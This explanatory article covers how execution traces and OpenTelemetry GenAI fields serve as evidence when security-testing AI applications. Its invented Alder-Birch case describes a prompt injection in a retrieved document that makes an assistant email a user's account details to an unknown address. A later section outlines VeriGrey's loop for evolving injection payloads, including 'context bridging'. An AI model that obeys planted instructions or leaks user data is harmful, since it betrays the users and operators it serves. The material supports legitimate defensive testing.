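# Execution traces as evidence in security assessments of AI applications

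## What a trace records and what an endpoint test cannot see

An execution trace is a linked record of the steps a software application took to handle one request. Engineers read traces to find out why a request was slow or failed. Security testers read them because an AI application may fetch confidential documents or send messages while producing an answer, and the answer may not show that it did either.

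### Applications, agents and tool calls

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates text. Few products consist of the model alone. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "LLM-enabled application" for the whole software system around the model, which also manages user interactions, business logic and security policies.

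Many such applications use retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model answers, the application searches a collection of documents for passages similar to the user's question and adds the best matches, called retrieved chunks, to the model's input. A general-purpose model can then answer from a company's own files, but anyone who can write to those files can also get text into the model's input.

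An agent is an application, or part of one, in which the model's output determines the next step, usually in a loop that runs until the task is complete. Agents act through tools, which are functions such as a database query or an email sender. A tool call is the model's request to run one of these functions, with arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model doesn't run tools itself. The application's own code runs most of them, and Anthropic's servers run a few, including web search. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the code, returns the output to the model, and receives a final answer or more tool calls. Ordinary software therefore handles each request before it is executed, and may check, change or drop it.

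In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues divide a typical request into eight stages. The user submits a prompt, and the application looks up the available tools. It then sends the model a combined prompt, often with retrieved documents. The model returns intermediate output and a plan for tool use. The application runs the tools, assembles a final prompt, obtains the final response and delivers it. An outsider sees only the user's prompt and the delivered answer. The paper also lists what an operator could log during the stages in between, such as the identifiers and ranks of retrieved documents and the outputs of tools.

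### Spans, attributes and the trace store

A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one step, such as a search, a model call or a tool call, and has a start and end time. *Traces*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for this kind of record-keeping, describes a scheme in which each span carries its own identifier, its trace's identifier and the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. The root span covers the whole request and has no parent. A program can use these identifiers to rebuild the tree of steps, even when the steps ran on different machines.

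Attributes are named fields on a span that hold further detail. In OpenTelemetry's example of a purchase in an online shop, they record the IDs of the user, the item and the cart. An AI application might record the name of a tool or the number of documents a search returned. Its operator also has to choose whether to record the text of prompts, answers, tool arguments and results, or only names, counts and times.

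Each span also has a status of Error, Ok, or Unset. Unset is the default and means that the operation finished without an error. The status shows only whether there was a technical failure. If an application successfully fetches a document that the user has no right to see, the span's status is still Unset, so a tester who filters the trace for errors will miss the unauthorized fetch.

A step leaves a span only if code, called instrumentation, creates one. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a common technique, which is to wrap each public method of an agent in a second function. When other code calls the method, the wrapper records the method's name, a summary of the arguments and the time. It then runs the original method and records either the duration and a summary of the result, or the error. For databases and web services, *AgentTrace* patches the standard libraries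 while the program runs, so the agent's developer doesn't have to write logging code. Because the wrapper summarizes arguments and results, a tester who needs the exact recipient of an email has to check that the wrapper kept it.

The tracing software's exporter then sends the spans to a trace store, a database or hosted platform where people search and read them.

### How a trace follows a request between services

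One request often passes through several services, such as a chat server, a document search and a mail service. Context propagation keeps their spans in one trace. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains that when service A calls service B, A includes the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span. B gives its new span the same trace identifier and sets A's span as the parent. On the web, both identifiers travel in traceparent, an HTTP header, which is a line of metadata attached to a request. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard *Trace Context* (2021) fixes the header's format: a version number, a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal characters, a parent identifier of 16, and flags, one of which indicates that the caller may have recorded trace data.

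The trace header does not prove who wrote it. OpenTelemetry warns that attackers may send forged headers to manipulate tracing data, and suggests that services ignore or sanitize headers from untrusted sources. If an application accepts trace identifiers from outside, a shared identifier is weaker evidence that two spans belong to the same request.

A separate header, baggage, can travel alongside. It holds name-value pairs chosen by the application's developers, such as "userId=alice", the example in W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024). Platforms must pass on every entry if there are at most 64 and they total at most 8,192 bytes. Beyond either limit, they may drop entries. Any service along the way may alter the entries. According to OpenTelemetry's *Baggage*, baggage has no built-in integrity checks, and automatic instrumentation adds it to most outgoing network requests,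 including those to third parties. Baggage does not appear on a span unless code copies it there.

If a customer's name in a span came from baggage, some earlier service attached it, and it does not prove that anyone authenticated the user as that customer's employee. The baggage header can also leak data if it carries user or account identifiers to an outside company.

### Endpoint, grey-box and white-box testing

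Security testers classify their work by how much they know about a system's internal structure. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three grades. *Black box testing* assumes no such knowledge, *focused testing* (NIST's term for grey-box testing) assumes some, and *white box testing* assumes explicit and substantial knowledge. Endpoint testing is black-box testing of an application through its interface. The three grades compare as follows for an AI application.

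| | Endpoint test | Grey-box test with traces | White-box test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester sees | Requests, answers and response times | The same, plus the recorded searches, model calls and tool calls | Source code, configuration and access rules; sometimes the model's weights |
| What stays hidden | Every step between request and answer | Steps without instrumentation, the code, the model's internals | What happened in a particular run, unless a trace or log exists |

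The labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are used loosely. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), white-box access means access to the model's weights and internal computations, whereas a tester of ordinary software would take it to mean access to the application's source code. The paper also notes that there are many degrees of grey-box access. An agreement for an assessment is therefore clearer if it lists the materials the tester will get.

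*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses a hypothetical incident to show how an investigation depends on access. A financial firm's assistant, built on another company's model, steers clients toward a fraudulent product and triggers an unauthorized transaction. The firm has the prompts, document stores and tool-call traces, so it can compare them and rerun the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who has only the outputs must infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with much lower confidence. This argument rests on a constructed case, but there is experimental support for the value of partial access like the firm's. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the tools that agents called during testing and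 found more flaws than its black-box baseline did.

### An invented example: Alder and Birch

In an invented case, a software firm runs a support assistant for two customer companies, Alder and Birch. Each company has uploaded private documents, and the firm's rules forbid showing one company's documents to the other's users. An Alder employee asks how to change the notification settings, and the assistant names the correct menu and button.

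That exchange produced five spans, all with the same trace identifier. The operator has switched on content capture. Times are in seconds after the question arrived.

| Span | Parent | Time | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | None (root) | 0.0–4.2 | User: an Alder employee. The question and the final answer |
| Retrieval | Agent run | 0.1–0.3 | Three chunks: two from the public help guide, one from a private Birch document |
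| Model call | Agent run | 0.3–1.9 | Input: the question and the three chunks. Output: a request to send an email |
| Email tool call | Agent run | 1.9–2.3 | Recipient: records@example.net. Body: the employee's name and account number. Result: "sent" |
| Final model call | Agent run | 2.3–4.1 | Input: the earlier text and the email result. Output: the settings instructions |

The Birch chunk contains an instruction for any assistant to email the user's details to records@example.net. Nobody at Alder or the software firm recognizes the address. All five spans have the status Unset.

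An endpoint test would have recorded a harmless question and a correct answer after 4.2 seconds, with no error or confidential text, and counted this as a pass. A tester could look for a specific flaw from outside, for example by placing a unique phrase in a Birch document and then asking for it from an Alder account, but only if they already had that flaw in mind. They would probably miss the stray email, because they would have to control the mailbox that received it. Endpoint testing has one advantage over the trace, which is that it shows what an outsider can obtain. A Birch chunk in the model's input does not prove that an Alder employee could get the assistant to print it.

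In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured how often groups of cooperating agents leak private data without showing it in the final answer. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, each with a set of private fields and a list of the fields that the task required, and then checked the final answers, the messages between agents and the shared memory. In 2,076 of 4,979 runs (41.7%), the final answer was clean but the messages or the memory contained private data they should not have held. This figure is a share of all runs, although the abstract describes it as the share of violations that an output-only audit misses. At least one channel leaked in 68.9% of runs, so a tester who read only the final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak. The tester would also have rated the groups safer than single agents, because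 the groups' final answers leaked less often (27.2% against 43.2%).

The models in that study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Its definition of a leak is a larger concern. El Yagoubi and colleagues count unnecessary private data passed between two agents of the same system as a leak, even if no outsider receives it, and an assessor with a less strict rule would count fewer cases. The result is good evidence that final answers are a poor guide to what data moves inside an application, but it does not measure the rate of exploitable flaws.

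### Four claims that a finding may need

A security finding about the Alder request could make up to four claims: that a step happened, that it broke a rule, that untrusted input caused it, and that it had an effect. Each claim needs different evidence, and reports that don't separate them tend to overstate what the tester knows.

A trace alone can show that a step happened, if the instrumentation works and nobody has tampered with the record. The retrieval span lists the Birch document. The email span records that the application ran its email function with that recipient. The model call before it would not have been enough to show this, because it contains only the request to run the function.

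Judging whether a step broke a rule requires knowing the rule, which is usually in a contract or an access policy outside the trace. Birch, for example, might have agreed to share that document with every customer. The trace comes closest to being sufficient evidence when it records that an authorization check refused the user access to the document and that the application ignored the refusal.

Cause is harder to establish. The Birch chunk entered the model's input, and the model's next output was a request to email the address in that chunk. If the address appears nowhere else in the input, the match is strong circumstantial evidence that the chunk led to the email request. A tester who wants stronger evidence should rerun the original request many times with the sentence and many times without it, keeping everything else unchanged. Repeated runs are needed because a model's output can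 vary on the same input.

The word "sent" in the email span is only the value that the email function returned. In sample code from OpenAI's guide, the email function prints the recipient and the text and returns the status "sent" without sending a message. To confirm that the Alder email went out, the tester would need the mail server's delivery log. A span can also understate what happened. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a monitor inside the application may record a successful "execute script" call while the operating system records a process writing to a file, and neither record explains the other. Its system therefore captures both the model's network traffic and the operating system's events and links them. In one trial, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to read the machine's file of user accounts and send it to an outside server, and the combined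 record covered the whole chain from the web page to the transmission.

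## Which fields the tracing conventions define

To find the Birch document or the stray email in a real trace, a tester has to search by field name. The names depend on the tracing convention the application's instrumentation follows. OpenTelemetry publishes one for generative AI, in which most names begin with `gen_ai`. The convention's working group formed in April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from a database company. The group first covered model calls and later added agents, tools and searches.

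A convention defines names and meanings, but it doesn't create spans. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can emit valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means.

### Span types

The field `gen_ai.operation.name` identifies the kind of step, which is usually `chat` for a model call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields for the provider, the requested model, the model that generated the response, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the reason generation stopped. If that reason is `tool_calls`, the model generated a tool call, and a tester can see this without the text of the prompt or response.

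The provider field is less reliable. The instrumentation fills it with a best guess, because many companies offer other companies' models through an interface that looks like OpenAI's. A tester who wants to know which company received customer data should also check `server.address`.

A `retrieval` span covers a document search, and an `execute_tool` span covers a tool's execution. Tools often run in the application's own code, where automatic instrumentation may miss them, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add `execute_tool` spans by hand.

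An `invoke_agent` span covers an agent's run, and the model and tool calls are normally nested beneath it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields on this span for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for a conversation identifier. The conversation identifier is useful when an attack takes several turns, because each request would have its own trace. For example, a user might upload a poisoned file in one request and trigger its hidden instruction in the next. The tester can use the identifier to find both traces, provided the instrumentation had it readily available.

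An `invoke_workflow` span covers a sequence of steps that developers fixed in advance, so a tester can compare the recorded steps with the intended ones. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a later list of fields, adds `gen_ai.workflow.name` for this span.

### Requirement levels

Each field has a requirement level. Instrumentation must always fill a required field. It must fill a conditionally required field when a stated condition holds, for example when a conversation identifier is available. It should fill a recommended field by default, and it fills an opt-in field only if someone turns it on. The levels below are for the fields a security tester is most likely to want.

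| Field | Span | What a tester can learn | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Model call, agent | The text given to the model, including earlier tool results | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | Model call, agent | The model's answer and its requests for tools | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Model call, agent | The developer's standing instructions | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Model call | The tools the model could have asked for | Opt-in |
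| `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | Retrieval | The search query | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Retrieval | Which documents came back | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Tool | The recipient of an email, the text of a database query | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Tool | What the tool returned | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Tool | Which tool ran | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Tool | Which of the model's requests the tool run belongs to | Recommended, if available |
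| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | Retrieval, agent | Which collection the application searched | Conditionally required |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | Agent | Which agent ran | Conditionally required |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Model call, agent | Which conversation the step belongs to | Conditionally required |

All eight fields that hold content are opt-in, so an application can follow the convention exactly and still give a tester only names, counts and times. No `gen_ai` field at any level records which user an agent is acting for or the outcome of an access check.

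When an operator turns on `gen_ai.retrieval.documents`, each entry should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. The convention doesn't require the document's text, its owner or the group of users allowed to read it, and the trace may omit them. A tester therefore also needs access to the document store, or a list that matches identifiers to owners.

Tool definitions may also be missing from a trace. They show what the model could have done, and the model reads their descriptions, so an attacker who controls a description can plant instructions in it. In spring 2026 OpenTelemetry recommended against recording definitions by default because of their size. The later list recommends only against recording their optional properties by default. A tester should check whether the trace contains the descriptions. If a tool ran, its description may also be on the tool span, where it is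 a recommended field.

Some content can appear in both the messages of a model call and the tool span. In OpenTelemetry's example of a weather assistant, the input messages of a model call include the model's earlier request for the tool `get_weather`, with the argument "Paris", and the tool's reply. If an operator records messages but not tool arguments, the tester can still read the model's request. But the application may have changed the arguments before it ran the tool, and the tester could see that change only in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` on the tool span. If both fields are recorded, the tester can match the request to the tool run by its call identifier and compare the arguments.

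### Three ways of recording content

OpenTelemetry gives developers three options for system instructions, inputs and outputs. The default is not to record them.

With the second option, the instrumentation writes the text onto the span. OpenTelemetry considers this best for environments such as pre-production, where the volume is manageable and privacy rules don't apply or are already met. It is also the most convenient option for a tester, who can read a step and its text together. But long prompts can exceed a trace store's size limits, and instrumentation may let operators shorten or filter messages. If a tool cuts each message after a fixed length, a planted instruction near the end of a long document will be missing from the trace even though the model received it.

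The third option is to keep the text in separate storage and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, because the operator can then give engineers the traces without giving them users' messages. Greptime reports that most teams end up with this arrangement in production but gives no figures. A tester then needs permission for both stores and the name of the reference field, because the convention doesn't define one yet.

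Uploading to separate storage usually depends on a hook, a function that the application's developers supply and the instrumentation calls with the text. The hook can alter the text, for instance to remove names, and any copy on the span should then contain the altered version. The instrumentation should call the hook even when it does not keep the trace. Many operators keep only a sample of their traces, so the text of a request may exist even if its spans were not kept.

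An opt-in event named `gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details` can also record the messages in a log entry separate from the span. Operators may store log entries under different rules, so a tester who finds no messages on the spans should ask about the logs before concluding that the messages weren't kept. Wang notes that support for this event varies between programming languages.

An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* had a looser default, which allowed instrumentation to capture prompts and answers as long as operators could turn capture off. An application with an old tracing library may therefore hold a lot of text, including personal data, that nobody chose to collect.

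### Two Alder spans with real field names

Suppose the support assistant keeps every company's documents in one collection named `support-docs`. With invented identifiers and scores, the retrieval and email spans from the Alder request would look like this.

| Span | Field | Default settings | Content capture on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `retrieval` | `retrieval` |
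| Retrieval | `gen_ai.data_source.id` | `support-docs` | `support-docs` |
| Retrieval | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | Absent | "change notification settings" |
| Retrieval | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Absent | `help-12` (0.91), `help-15` (0.88), `doc-5521` (0.84) |
| Email | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | `execute_tool` |
| Email | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `send_email` | `send_email` |
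| Email | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_7Qd2` | `call_7Qd2` |
| Email | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Absent | To: records@example.net. Body: the employee's name and account number |
| Email | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Absent | Status: "sent" |

With default settings, the retrieval span is identical to that of a harmless request. The email span is still useful because a question about notification settings gives the assistant no reason to send an email. A tester who sees `send_email` in the trace therefore knows to ask for the mail server's log.

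With content capture on, the tester can read the recipient directly. The Birch document appears only as `doc-5521`, so the tester has to look up that identifier to learn whose document it is. The planted instruction is in `gen_ai.input.messages` on the model call between these two spans.

The evidence in a trace also depends on how the data is organized. If each company had its own collection, the default retrieval span would have listed `birch-docs` as its data source, and a tester could have spotted, without content capture, that an Alder user had searched Birch's files.

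### How MCP split one execution into two traces

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an AI application use tools in a separate program, called an MCP server. The MCP client is the part of the application that sends requests to the server. The email tool in the example could be on such a server, perhaps one that another company runs.

Under this arrangement, the client's and server's instrumentation used to produce separate traces with different trace identifiers. The agent's trace showed a tool call and its result. The server's work in between, such as its database queries, appeared only in the server's trace, which did not include the question that led to that work.

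The usual `traceparent` header didn't solve this, because MCP messages don't always travel over the web. A server on the same computer often receives them through standard input and output, which carry plain text between two programs and have no headers. The sender instead puts the header's contents inside the message, under the key `traceparent` in a metadata field called `_meta`. The server reads them and continues the trace as a web service would.

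The client's span (for example, `tools/call send_email`) and the server's span then belong to one tree, which can also include spans from anything the server calls. In April 2025, Arize's *Tracing For MCP Client Server Applications* (2025) announced a library that did this. A week later, Cole's *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions* (2025) proposed writing the practice into the protocol. Cole was concerned that developers would choose different names for the key, since a server that looks for `traceparent` won't find `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`. The proposal is now final, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July 2026 version includes the fixed names.

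Fixed names help only where both programs use them. According to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, a guide to the official Python library, client and server spans are linked automatically if both programs use that library. If the client sends no trace information, the server's span attaches to any span already active on the server. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has to patch the library's 1.x versions to join the traces, while the 2.x versions join them natively. The quickest way to check the link is to make one harmless tool call and see whether the client's span is the parent of the server's span.

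A joined trace may still contain little information about what the tool did. By default, a tool-call span from the Python library has the method, the protocol version, a request number and the tool's name. The guide lists no fields for arguments or results. The server also discards its spans until someone installs an exporter. If the server belongs to another company, its spans normally go to that company's trace store, but the tester can use the shared trace identifier to request the exact spans.

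If the traces remain separate, a tester can try to match them by time, tool name, request number and `mcp.session.id`, which identifies a connection between client and server. Request numbers are weak evidence because different clients may use the same ones. The session identifier is being phased out because the July 2026 version of MCP removes sessions. Servers that need to keep state between calls can issue an identifier, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. This identifier links calls just as well, but it is recorded in an opt-in field.

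Counting spans in a joined trace can also overstate the number of actions, because one MCP call may produce both a client span and a server span. A count of emails sent should therefore use spans from one side only. If the agent's own instrumentation has already created an `execute_tool` span, the MCP instrumentation should add its fields to that span instead of creating another.

### Versions and current status

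The convention's version determines which fields a tester can expect. Greptime lists these changes:

| Version | Main changes for a tester |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Messages move from one event per message to the combined input, output and system-instruction fields. `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | Tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | MCP spans |
| 1.40 | Retrieval spans |
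| 1.41 | `invoke_workflow`; the tool's name becomes part of the tool span's name; separate forms of `invoke_agent` for remote and local agents |

Version 1.39 of the convention did not yet define a standard retrieval span, so instrumentation that follows it may record none even when the application ran a search.

Many applications still record the old fields by default. OpenTelemetry told the makers of instrumentation that used version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep this default so that existing dashboards wouldn't break. Operators get the new fields by setting the variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. Without that setting, a search for `gen_ai.provider.name` may return nothing, even though the same information is under `gen_ai.system`. Assessors can save time by asking the operator for the library version and this setting before writing queries.

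In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the generative-AI and MCP conventions out of its main collection into a separate repository so they could change on their own schedule. Version 1.42.0 of the main collection marks the old definitions as deprecated only because they have moved.

Wang checked the new repository on 21 August 2026 and found the conventions still in Development, with no official release, although some trade pages report that they became stable in June. The specification's spring 2026 text gives every `gen_ai` field the status Development. The tracing vendor OpenObserve nevertheless describes the core fields for model calls, including `gen_ai.request.model` and the token counts, as stable or close to it. Names may change again, so a report that quotes a field should give the version it came from.

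### OpenInference and the tracing tools

Several tracing tools have their own fields. OpenInference is a convention from Arize, the company behind the tracing tool Phoenix. It is older than OpenTelemetry's convention, according to Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on Kubernetes. LangSmith, from the makers of the LangChain toolkit, and the open-source Langfuse use a more general format in which every step has an input and an output.

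| | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference (Phoenix) | LangSmith | Langfuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of step | `gen_ai.operation.name` | `openinference.span.kind` | `run_type` | `type` |
| Text given to the model | `gen_ai.input.messages` | `llm.input_messages` | `inputs` | `input` |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | `retrieval.documents` | `outputs` of the search step | `output` of the search step |
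| Tool arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `input.value` | `inputs` | `input` |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `session.id` | A metadata entry | `sessionId` |
| User | No `gen_ai` field | `user.id` | A metadata entry | `userId` |
| Content recorded by default | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its function wrapper |

The last row matters most to a tester. OpenInference, LangSmith and Langfuse record inputs and outputs unless the operator hides them, so an assessor with access to one of these tools will often find full prompts and tool arguments. Traces from an application with plain OpenTelemetry defaults would contain neither.

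OpenInference is also more useful for retrieval. Its document entry has fields for the text and metadata as well as the identifier and score. On the Alder request, a Phoenix user could probably have read the Birch passage on the retrieval span itself. If the developers had stored the owning company as metadata, the span would have included that too. Like a name copied from baggage, the user fields don't prove who was logged in.

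Vendors also add their own fields. TrueFoundry, the company that published Wang's article, sells a gateway through which applications send their model calls. Its exported spans carry request text in `tfy.input` and `tfy.output` unless the operator excludes it. A tester who searched those spans only for `gen_ai` fields could wrongly conclude that they held no prompts.

Operators can translate one convention into another, and Kube Agentic Networking suggests doing this in the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives spans from applications and forwards them to a trace store. Translation can lose evidence. For example, a rule that converts OpenInference documents to OpenTelemetry's minimum form would keep the identifier and score but drop the passage. If a trace contains less than expected from the tool's defaults, the tester should ask whether the Collector changed it and whether the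 original spans still exist.

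## Tool calls as evidence and as a guide for further tests

The statement "the assistant called the email tool" can mean that the model output a request to send an email, that the application ran its email function, or that a message reached a mailbox. Each meaning needs its own evidence, even when every optional trace field is enabled.

### Proposed calls, executed calls and effects

A proposed call is a request in the model's output to run a tool. An executed call is one where the application ran the tool's code. An effective call is an executed call that changed something in an outside system or delivered data to it.

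| Claim | Where to look | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model proposed a call | Model-call span: the finish reason `tool_calls`, and the request itself in `gen_ai.output.messages` | Whether the application ran the tool |
| The application executed the call | An `execute_tool` span with the same call identifier, preferably with a recorded result | Whether an outside system acted |
| The application contacted an outside system | An HTTP span beneath the tool span | Whether that system did what the request asked |
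| The call had an effect | The outside system's own record, such as a mail server's delivery log | Which model request led to it, unless the two records share an identifier |

Many tools reach outside services over HTTP. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* defines a span for each outgoing request. The span must include the server's address, the full URL, and the response's status code if a response arrived. It has a field for the size of the request's body but none for the text. An HTTP span beneath the email tool's span would show that the application contacted the mail provider, but the tester would have to get the message from the tool's arguments.

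What counts as an effect depends on the attack. A tester needs the bank's record to prove that a fraudulent payment went through, but an outgoing request may be enough to prove that data left the application. If the request's URL contains a stolen password, a "404 Not Found" reply confirms that a server received the password, unless a proxy produced the reply. OpenTelemetry recommends the status Error for the span that records such a request, so a tester who discards failed calls would lose this proof.

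### Blocked calls

Many applications check proposed tool calls with a filter, often called a guardrail, and what the trace shows for a blocked call depends on where the developers put the filter. If it runs before the instrumented tool function, a blocked call leaves no `execute_tool` span. If it runs inside that span, the span exists even though the tool's code never ran. Microsoft recommends the second layout for its agent tracing library, with the guardrail's span as a child of the model-call or tool span it protects. With this layout, a tester who finds an `execute_tool` span has to look beneath it for a denial before concluding that the tool ran.

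In Microsoft's sample code, the guardrail span's decision field starts as "allow" and changes to "deny" once the evaluation has finished. If a program built this way crashed during the evaluation, the field could still contain "allow" even though the check never finished.

A recorded result is better evidence that a tool ran than the span alone. OpenTelemetry defines `gen_ai.tool.call.result` as the value a tool returned if its execution succeeded. The tester should still read the value, because an application might put its refusal message there.

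When there is no tool span, the filter may have blocked the call, or the tool may lack instrumentation. Testing one harmless call that the filter allows will usually distinguish the two. If the allowed call produces a span, the absence of one after a blocked call is good evidence that the tool did not run. The blocked call may still belong in the security report, since the model attempted a call it should not have and only the filter stopped it.

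### Errors and retries

Suppose the email span in the Alder request had the error type `timeout`, meaning that the application stopped waiting for the mail provider's reply. According to *RetryBench* (2026), a call that times out may have failed before it ran, may still be running, or may have finished without becoming visible to a later check. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that a system may not show a completed action immediately, so checking the outbox straight away would not establish whether the email was sent.

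*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents with artificial faults of this kind. In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the account's posts, published the announcement again and reported the task complete. Then the first post appeared as well. Counting successful publishing calls would have given one post instead of two. In another run, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini got a server error from its email tool, which led to a duplicate email.

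An HTTP request that the application deliberately cancels is easier to miss, because OpenTelemetry recommends leaving the span's status Unset and omitting the error type. The server may already have acted on the request. The remaining clue is the missing response status code.

Retries also complicate counting. If the model proposes the call again, the trace will normally contain a second `execute_tool` span with a new call identifier. If the HTTP library resends the request by itself, there is only one tool span. OpenTelemetry recommends a separate HTTP span for each attempt, with the attempt's number in `http.request.resend_count`, but permits a single span where the library doesn't expose its attempts. The number also includes resends after redirects and authorization failures, so a value of 3 doesn't mean the application tried to send the email four times.

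Even two complete attempts may have only one effect. A sender can attach an idempotency key, a unique value that lets the receiver recognize a repeated request and avoid acting twice. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, another Claude Opus 5.5 agent attached such a key to a Mastodon post, and its retry after a timeout left exactly one post. The key was one of the tool's arguments, so a tester would see it only with content capture on. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes a design in which the sender treats an outcome as unknown after a lost reply and resolves it by querying or retrying with the same identifier. A tester can also ask the outside system's operator for the record under that identifier.

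Recorded arguments may also differ from what the tool acted on. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) compares the calls agents sent with what the tools received, and includes cases where part of a call was lost in the shell, the program that interprets text commands. If the exact command matters to a finding, the tester should get it from the receiving end.

### Untrusted text in tool arguments

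In security testing, a sink is a sensitive operation, such as sending email, running a command or querying a database, and a source is a place where untrusted text enters, such as a web page or an uploaded document. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) uses "taint-style" for flaws in which untrusted input flows into sensitive operations. Testers can often follow that flow through the code of ordinary software, but in an agent part of it goes through a language model, and the text may first become visible again in the tool's arguments.

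The recipient of the Alder email matched an address in the Birch chunk. A tester can get clearer evidence by planting a long random string in a test document and searching the arguments of later tool calls for it. A chance match is practically impossible, so finding the string shows that text from the document reached the function.

A match between a tool call and a document doesn't establish that the document caused the call. *AttriGuard* (2026) explains that in legitimate work the user's instruction is the main cause of a tool call, while outside text supplies evidence and details. If an Alder employee asks the assistant to send a form to the address in the help guide, the recipient will match the guide even though nothing is wrong. In an attack, the outside text determines which action the agent takes. *AttriGuard* therefore classifies each call by whether the user's task justifies it,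 given the steps so far. It also warns that judgements based on plausibility are easy to manipulate. An attacker can write a planted instruction that sounds like normal business.

A tester can also wrongly clear a call because its arguments match no untrusted text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) describes how untrusted text can affect an agent after the model has reworded it, by influencing a decision, or through memory carried into a later session. For example, a false note that a customer was promised a refund might lead to a refund call whose only argument is a genuine order number. Wen's tool, NeuroTaint, searches recorded traces for such connections using evidence about meaning and cause. It detected flows from source to sink substantially better than an earlier system, FIDES, on Wen's own benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*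 (2026) also concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from a text's influence as well as its content.

Asking a language model to find the faulty step in a whole trace is a weak substitute for rerunning the request with the suspect text changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% for picking the right step on the Who&When benchmark.

### Grey-box fuzzing

Traces can also help a tester choose the next input. In fuzzing, a program makes many small changes to an input, runs the software on each version and checks for failures. A black-box fuzzer makes these changes without information about the run. A grey-box fuzzer records some information about each run, and if an input produces new behaviour, it keeps that input and makes more changes to it. It can then reach a deep flaw through a series of inputs that each get slightly further.

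For ordinary software, "new behaviour" usually means that an input reached a new branch of the code. This works well, and OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source projects, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue in their work on VeriGrey that branches are a poor measure for agents. An agent may run the same code whether it reads a file or overwrites it, because the model chooses which tool to call. VeriGrey therefore uses the sequence of tool calls to identify new behaviour.

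### VeriGrey

VeriGrey looks for indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. It needs an agent it can run repeatedly, an ordinary user task and a list of attack goals.

1. VeriGrey wraps the agent's tool functions so that every call adds the tool's name and arguments to a list.
2. It puts each attack goal into a standard template, runs the user task with the resulting text planted in the agent's material, and stores the sequence of tool calls.
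3. It selects a stored text and decides how many variants to make. The text earns one variant if it led to a new tool, one if it led to a new transition between tools, and one if the whole sequence was new.
4. A language model writes the variants. It receives the attack goal, a guess at the user's task, the text that failed and the tool calls that followed it.
5. VeriGrey runs the agent on each variant. If the attack goal succeeds, it saves the result as a vulnerability. If the goal fails but the sequence of tool calls is new, it stores the variant for further changes.

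Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. In step 4, the language model also has to present the attack goal as a necessary part of the user's task. Zhang and colleagues call this context bridging, and they introduced it because models often recognize and ignore planted instructions unrelated to the user's request.

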